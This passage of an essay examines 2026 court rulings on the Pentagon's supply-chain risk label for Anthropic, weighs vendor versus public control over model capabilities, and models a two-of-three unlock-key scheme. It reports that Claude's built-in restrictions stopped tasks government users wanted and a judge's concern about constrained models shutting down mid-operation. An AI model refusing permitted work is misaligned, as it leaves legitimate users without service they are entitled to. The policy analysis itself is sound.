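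### The California ruling

On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. Section 3252 concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a national security system, plant harmful functions in it or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin read this as covering covert acts, but Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She reasoned that many technology suppliers could hide something in an update, and that Anthropic differed from them only in having asked questions and argued in public.

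Lin also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The Pentagon had declared that no less intrusive measure would work, but its files contained no evidence that it had considered any. The government also weakened its own case by threatening to compel Anthropic's services as essential days before calling the company a danger, and by later discussing working with Anthropic on Mythos. Lin stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

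### The D.C. Circuit's decision

The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), No. 26-1049, came out the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for himself and Judge Neomi Rao. Their reasoning on the vendor's influence runs in four steps:

1. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. It requires no bad motive. As Bot Mutiny quotes the opinion, the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".
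2. Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude. These had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users wanted, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.
3. The Pentagon will need new versions, since it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".
4. Anthropic can therefore affect military systems through training, even without a kill switch.

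Katsas accepted that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions". But he took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), and concluded that balancing such risks was up to the president and the secretary. He also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation.

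Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" in the statute meant deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, because it appears in a list with words such as "sabotage". In her view, Congress hadn't meant to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's terms and risking a designation. At the hearing in May she had called the Pentagon's action "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

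The two rulings are legally compatible because they interpret different statutes, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute. Their accounts of why the government acted are harder to reconcile.

Katsas has a good point about future versions. A customer that needs a new model every few months depends on its vendor's decisions even if the vendor can't alter the current one, much as F-35 owners depend on American updates. But the Pentagon tests each version before using it. If a new version of Claude refused too many requests, the Pentagon could keep the old one while it changed suppliers. That makes a sudden failure during an operation less likely than the majority's language suggests, though testing can't cover every request a soldier will make.

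The majority's definition is also very broad. Every large AI company trains its models to refuse something, so every one of them could "deny" a function. CCIA, a technology trade association, similarly objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain. A vendor that sold the government a model with a working remote lock would be easier to exclude than Anthropic was.

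On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the panel or the full court. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court hadn't decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. Morse bases this prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings in favour of the executive. The exclusion under the 2018 law remains in force.

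### The argument for vendor control

The case for giving the vendor the last word rests on four premises:

1. Whoever decides must understand what the model can do and how it fails, and the vendor understands this best.
2. Misuse can do damage within hours, and the vendor can see it and stop it fastest.
3. Governments sometimes want to use a new capability in ways that the law doesn't yet restrain, so somebody outside government should be able to decline.
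4. Customers can go elsewhere, so a vendor's wrongful refusal does limited harm.

One objection to the first premise is that regulators approve medicines they know less well than the manufacturers do, by demanding data and running their own checks. A defender of vendor control can answer that a medicine stays the same for decades, while a new model may arrive before officials have finished reviewing the last one. That is a reason to let the vendor act first, but it doesn't rule out letting someone else correct the vendor afterwards.

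Speed is a good reason to let a vendor lock a capability, but not to give it the final say on unlocking one. The argument from speed also applies only where the vendor can see the requests, and Anthropic couldn't see them on the Pentagon's systems.

Hegseth's accusation that Anthropic was trying to seize "veto power" over military decisions bears on the third premise. The company's lawyer replied that if Claude doesn't suit the government, the government can choose not to buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). A supplier doesn't have a veto if the customer can replace it, and Hegseth had himself told Anthropic that he had many other vendors to choose from.

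But that reply relies on the fourth premise, which undercuts the third. If the Pentagon can easily get the same ability from a competitor, Anthropic's refusal protects no American from surveillance, and if it can't, the refusal does decide what the military may do. Supporters of vendor control can still argue that a refusal makes a disagreement public, so courts and legislators can take it up. This happened in the dispute over Claude, but few smaller companies could bear the harm Anthropic suffered.

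### The argument for public control

A dangerous capability can injure people who have no contract with the vendor or its customers. Advocates of public control argue that these people should have some say over who may use the capability, through institutions they can vote out or take to court. A vendor can't give them that say because it answers mainly to its owners and customers, so advocates conclude that public authorities should be able to overrule the vendor. For military uses, they also argue that an elected government must be able to rely on its weapons and software in an emergency, whatever a supplier thinks of the operation.

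Most of the problems are with the second premise, because "the public" has in practice meant a few officials. No law required AI companies to accept Hegseth's demand when he made it, and Lin found that the government had retaliated against a critic. The June order ended before any court could review it. Defenders of public control can reply that these are arguments for better laws and faster courts. They can also point out that Anthropic got a judge to examine the Pentagon's reasons in detail, while a security researcher whom Anthropic turns away gets no comparable hearing.

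A harder objection to giving the US government override authority is that it would make foreign customers' access more dependent on a government that isn't accountable to them. A Canadian hospital might depend on an American model, for example, but its patients generally can't vote in American elections. An international body could in principle represent these users, but none has override authority, and creating one that does would take much longer than training the next model.

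Public institutions have the better claim to decide which capabilities need a lock and who may appeal, while a vendor is better at operating the locks from hour to hour. Neither argument gives any one holder a good claim to override the others.

### Requiring two of three holders

Suppose that a vendor, a government agency and an independent trustee share an unlock key, and any two of them can use it. Cryptographers have known how to do this since 1979, when Adi Shamir published a method of sharing secrets. Take a secret number $s$ and a random number $a$, and define

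$$f(x) = s + ax$$

with arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime number. The holders receive $f(1)$, $f(2)$ and $f(3)$. Two points determine a straight line, so any two holders can recover $s$. One point fits every possible secret, so a thief who steals one share learns nothing. Clipper's split key was similar but needed both parts. An intruder could still copy the key from the machine where the shares come together. Newer methods avoid this by letting each holder sign part of the permission separately.

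Now suppose that each holder has a 5 per cent chance of being compromised, meaning that a thief or a corrupt employee can approve a bad request in its name. Each also has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly refusing a good request. If the holders are independent, the chance that at least two of the three fail is

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3$$

where $p$ is the chance that one of them fails. With $p = 0.05$ this gives 0.00725, or about 0.7 per cent. With $p = 0.10$ it gives 0.028, or 2.8 per cent.

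| Approvals needed | Wrongful unlocking | Wrongful blocking |
|---|---|---|
| One holder, acting alone | 5% | 10% |
| Any one of three | 14.3% | 0.1% |
| Any two of three | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.01% | 27.1% |

Requiring approval from two of three keyholders results in fewer wrongful unlocks and fewer blocked good requests than relying on a single holder. Requiring all three almost eliminates wrongful unlocks but blocks more than a quarter of good requests. The right choice depends on the capability. A vendor might reasonably require two of three for exploit development and all three for something that could cause a pandemic.

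The figures don't account for delay. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet addresses, signs some of the most important address records at ceremonies that several outside keyholders must attend. In February 2020 it postponed one for several days because a safe wouldn't open. The delay didn't matter much because ICANN had planned well ahead, but an analyst responding to an attack couldn't wait that long.

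One way to reduce the problem is to have different rules for suspending access and granting it. Any holder could suspend access for, say, 48 hours, but a longer suspension would need a second holder's agreement. The vendor could then stop an attack quickly, but neither it nor a government could block access indefinitely on its own. Repeat suspensions would need a limit, because a holder could otherwise use them to get around the rule.

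### When the holders aren't independent

The multiplication in that example is valid only if the holders' failures are independent. Suppose instead that all three use the same login software, and that there is a 2 per cent chance of an intruder using it to take over all of them at once. If each holder's total risk stays at 5 per cent, the chance of wrongful unlocking rises from 0.7 to about 2.3 per cent. If every compromise came through the shared software, the chance would be 5 per cent, the same as with a single holder.

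Shared suppliers are an easily overlooked risk. The vendor, agency and trustee might keep their key shares in the same brand of secure hardware or on the same cloud, or hire the same contractor to run their systems. Outsiders reportedly reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's environment, so a breach through a supplier isn't a remote possibility.

A common government causes the same problem for refusals. Suppose that half of each holder's 10 per cent chance of refusing wrongly comes from an official order to all three. Wrongful blocking then rises from 2.8 to about 5.8 per cent. A government that can give orders to only two of the holders can still supply the two approvals needed to unlock a capability or the two refusals needed to block it. Clipper's two escrow agents were both part of the executive branch, so splitting the keys protected them much better against theft from one office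 than against a president who controlled both. Anthropic's joint review of its highest access tier with the US government has a related weakness, because the government may be able to give Anthropic orders.

Placing the holders in different countries, with different suppliers, would make them more independent. It would also slow them down, and a foreign government might gain the power to block a hospital it has no responsibility for. The holders could still all make the same mistake if they relied on the same evidence. For example, three careful holders who check an applicant against one forged company registration will probably all approve the impostor.
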